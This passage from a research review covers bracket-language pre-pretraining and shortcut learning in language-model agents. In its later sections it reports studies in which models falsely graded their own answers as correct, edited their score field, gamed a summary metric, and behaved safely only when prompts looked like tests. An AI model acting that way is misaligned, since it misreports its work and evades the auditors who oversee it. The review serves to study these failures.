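Hu and colleagues' most successful language, *k-Shuffle Dyck*, has *k* types of bracket. Every bracket that opens must close, but pairs may cross, as in ( [ ) ]. They argue that a good preparatory language should have dependencies like those in natural language and be simple enough for a transformer to learn in a way that works for strings of any length.

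Models with 160 million parameters were trained for 500 steps on brackets and then for 10,000 steps on web text. They predicted the web text better than models that spent the first 500 steps on other web text. Training first on random strings made the predictions worse than skipping this first stage, so the benefit did not come from just any early training. Training on brackets for too many steps also made the predictions worse.

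To calculate the saving, suppose that an unprepared model needs 10,000 steps to reach a certain level of error, and a prepared model reaches it after 500 steps on brackets and 6,000 on text. The saving is

$$1-\frac{6{,}000+500}{10{,}000}=35\%.$$

Hu and colleagues found a saving of 33% for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.6 billion tokens of text. The prepared models also recognized grammatical sentences better. In the smaller models, attention heads that had learned to handle brackets remained important for grammar, which supported the explanation that brackets teach a model something about sentence structure.

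Three studies in 2026 retested the claim. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) used six European languages, two ways of splitting text into tokens, and three seeds for every set-up. The smallest models gained with all three seeds in seven of the eight English set-ups. In the other five languages, they gained with all three seeds in 13 of 40 set-ups, lost with all three in 6, and gained or lost depending on the seed in 21.

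If each result were a coin toss, about 5 of the 40 set-ups would gain every time and another 5 would lose every time. Thirteen gained every time, which suggests that the benefit is real in some cases, although the set-ups are not independent because several share the same unprepared models.

Riazhskykh and colleagues also tested whether the crossing brackets in k-Shuffle Dyck help by preparing a model for sentences in which the links between related words cross. If they do, languages with more crossing links should benefit more, but the researchers found no stable relationship between the two.

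*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. In its main comparison, which covered three model sizes and four mixtures of training text, training on brackets first raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations. In a longer run with 3 billion parameters, the model trained on brackets first scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the model without that step scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The bracket training therefore saved at least 21 billion tokens, and it used about 1% of the training compute.

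The benefit persisted at this scale, but the models did not consistently become better at grammar. A gain counted as stable if its average over the second half of training was larger than its standard deviation. Benchmark scores showed stable gains in 10 of the 12 combinations, and grammar in only one. The models more often became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text, with gains in all 12 combinations and stable gains in 7.

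Results from other synthetic tasks also suggest that the benefit comes from learning retrieval. Training a model to predict the states of a *neural cellular automaton*, a grid in which each cell changes according to its neighbours, involves no grammar but helped about as much as training on brackets (1.2 points against 1.3 with 3 billion parameters). Training on removing duplicates from a list lowered the average by 7.2 points. Matching a bracket or updating a cell requires finding a particular earlier position, whereas removing duplicates requires knowing only whether a token has appeared before. This difference is a plausible explanation, but the tasks differ in other ways too. Most results also come from one seed, so even effects that are stable within a run could change sign between runs, as Riazhskykh and colleagues found.

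Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, asked whether the unprepared models had been trained well enough for a fair comparison. They reproduced an earlier experiment in which preparation on cellular automata reduced a model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 5.4%. They then reduced the spread of the token embeddings' random starting values from 1 to 0.02. This alone reduced the unprepared model's perplexity by 9.0%, and the prepared model no longer had an advantage. The original benefit may therefore have come partly from compensating for poorly chosen starting values.

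Stern and colleagues also compared methods at equal total compute. With only 100 million tokens of natural text, models predicted new text better when they used all the compute for more passes over that text than when they used part of it for synthetic data. An 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens also did no better when 1% of those tokens came from brackets or automata.

These results do not directly contradict those of Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, who measured benchmark scores in models with up to 7 billion parameters and did not vary the starting values. Stern and colleagues drew their main conclusions from prediction error and used models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Training a 3-billion-parameter model from better starting values would show whether the benchmark gains remain. Hu and colleagues' finding has held up best for small English models. Their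 grammatical explanation has held up less well than the finding.

### A planted cue in an agent's questions

CoinRun suggests that reinforcement learning may teach a language-model agent to link an action to an irrelevant feature of a question if that feature coincides with the need for the action in training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Spurious Tool Use* with 500 factual questions, for which a web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python code is useful. All the questions came from existing collections.

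Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 7 billion parameters, rewarding it only for correct answers. In each run, they added one cue, such as an invented web index number, to every factual question. They then gave the trained model mathematics problems with and without the cue and recorded how often it searched the web.

| Cue in training | Searches on hard problems, with and without cue | Searches on school problems, with and without cue |
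|---|---|---|
| Web index number | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| Instruction about answer format | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| The word "reference" | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

In models trained without a cue, adding one during testing raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points. The cues therefore had a large effect, although even with the strongest one, the agent did not search on most problems.

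Accuracy on the final answers was a poor measure of this shortcut. The web index number increased searches on school problems by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The instruction about the answer format increased searches by only 9.5 points, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%. An agent can search needlessly, ignore the result and still solve the problem, so training that rewards only the answer does little to discourage these searches.

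The researchers next added the format instruction to some mathematics problems too, so the agent saw cases where the cue did not match the need for a search. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the search rate.

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Hard problems | School problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
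| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

As in the games, enough exceptions removed the shortcut. The games needed exceptions in at most about 10% of levels, but here exceptions in 20% of the cued questions were not enough. These shares are not strictly comparable, and each row comes from one run with one seed and only 30 training steps, so the sharp change may not fall exactly between 80% and 70%. The results suggest that exceptions help, but that a threshold from a game gives little idea of how many a language model needs.

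The reverse experiment, with code-related cues on the mathematics problems, produced no clear increase in unnecessary Python use on factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent links a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well. They point out that the agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics hardly changed. With only two tools, this explanation is hard to separate from other differences between searching and coding.

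In a further experiment, another language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 reward points for each unnecessary call. The cues then increased searches by at most 0.3 points. This remedy requires a judge that can recognize unnecessary calls, and they are easy to recognize when, for example, an agent searches the web to solve an equation.

The planted-cue experiment shows that shortcuts like those in games can form in a pre-trained model, but it is weaker evidence about goals. The agent linked the cue to searching, an intermediate step, and usually went on to answer the question it was asked. Nothing suggests that it began to pursue searching for its own sake.

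IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a related study by Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues, who trained language models in four environments with planted flaws. In one, models graded their own answers with only occasional audits and learned to report that they were right whether or not they were. In another, they could edit the field that held their score. In a third, the reward for a summary depended on how many words it shared with a reference text, and the models produced high-scoring summaries that were less useful.

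These three cases are mostly specification gaming, not goal misgeneralization. According to IBM Research, learning one exploit also helped models discover others, and models trained on a cheating model's outputs cheated more. The article gives no effect sizes, so it is evidence that these effects can occur but not of how strong they are.

### Skills from mock environments

An agent can learn useful skills in an artificial environment even if nobody knows which goal it has learned there. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large language model invented 15,096 tasks, such as fixing a faulty checkout service. Each task came with about four imaginary tools. Another language model simulated the tools and the user. The instructions left out important details, so the agent had to ask the user for them.

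The agent's reward was the average of the share of the task's subgoals it completed and the share of the required exchanges with the user it carried out. It received nothing if it did something forbidden, such as rebooting a system during a database repair. The training also included about 4,000 mathematics and search problems.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 42.9 on seven sets of tool-use tasks from other researchers. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family averaged 36.0 and did worse on all seven. Leaving details out of the instructions, so that the model had to ask for them, was an important part of the training. On airline tasks, the smaller model scored 15.0 before training, 22.0 after training with complete instructions, and 34.5 after training with missing details.

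The seven test sets have their own simulated environments, and in three of them a language model plays the customer. The results therefore show that skills carry over to unfamiliar simulations, but not that they carry over to serving real customers. The agents also improved on questions that required real web searches, though the 4,000 additional problems had given them some practice at this.

The tests do not show why the agent asks questions. It may have learned to ask when it lacks information, or to ask because asking usually earned a reward. A task with complete instructions could distinguish these, since any question would be unnecessary. But the tool-use tests score whether the agent left the environment in the right final state, so an agent that asked unnecessary questions could still get full marks.

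The mock environments also lack the exact rules that make other synthetic worlds useful for studying goals. A language model generates each tool's response, and only a record of earlier calls helps keep the responses consistent, so nobody can calculate an agent's regret.

### Why a finding may fail to carry over

One reason findings may not carry over is that pre-trained models have prior knowledge. A red cross means nothing to an untrained maze agent, so its effect depends on the network and the training, whereas a pre-trained model already associates a web index number with searching. When Yang and colleagues put code-related cues on the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer, unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 points. With a more meaningful cue, they rose by 39.2 points, so testing only the arbitrary cues would have made the risk look small. A synthetic world whose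 symbols mean nothing to the model may therefore underestimate a shortcut that fits what the model already knows, and presumably overestimate one that conflicts with it.

Large models also go through several stages of training, and a later stage can undo what an earlier one taught. Brown and Young's maze agents often kept preferences from their first goal, but Stern and colleagues found that a model's predictions of brackets, automata or computer code began to get worse as soon as they switched it to natural text. Mixing the earlier material into 5% of every batch prevented this, but did not reliably improve predictions of natural text. A model might forget how to predict brackets and still keep some useful habit from them, so the worse predictions are only indirect evidence that the benefit of the earlier training had gone. They do show that we can't assume learning will persist through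 a change as large as the one from brackets to English because it persisted in a maze.

Later training can also change which rule a model follows without making it worse at the original task. Mueller and colleagues tested a GPT-3.5 model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It did at least as well as the other GPT-3.5 models they tested on sentences like the examples, but on sentences that distinguish the two rules, it did worse than models fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Mueller and colleagues call this result preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

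Natural data may also contain cues that nobody has listed. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues could not identify every grammatical feature that might reveal a verb's subject in four languages, some of which, such as German and Russian, mark gender as well as number. They therefore removed every sentence with any noun phrase between subject and verb, whether or not it distinguished the two rules. As a result, the two training sets differ in more than the evidence. The text without the evidence probably has shorter subjects and simpler sentences overall, which could also affect learning.

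Some results are true only of small models or small amounts of data. In additional experiments, Stern and colleagues added bracket and automaton data to a fixed amount of natural text instead of replacing some of the text. Both kinds of data improved predictions when the model had 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even with the best starting values, but the benefit disappeared at 1 billion tokens. Similarly, Chan and colleagues' model with 1 billion parameters behaved much like the transformers trained on synthetic data, and only the larger models behaved differently.

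Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested. In the fourth environment that IBM Research describes, models received harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. They learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely when it suggested ordinary use. An auditor who writes formal, carefully spelled prompts could find nothing wrong, while a user who makes typing errors gets a harmful answer. The researchers built this flaw into the training, so the result does not show how often deployed models behave this way. But it does mean that a disambiguating case can give the wrong answer if it looks like a test. An artificial world with invented names and unusual rules may be especially easy to recognize as a test.
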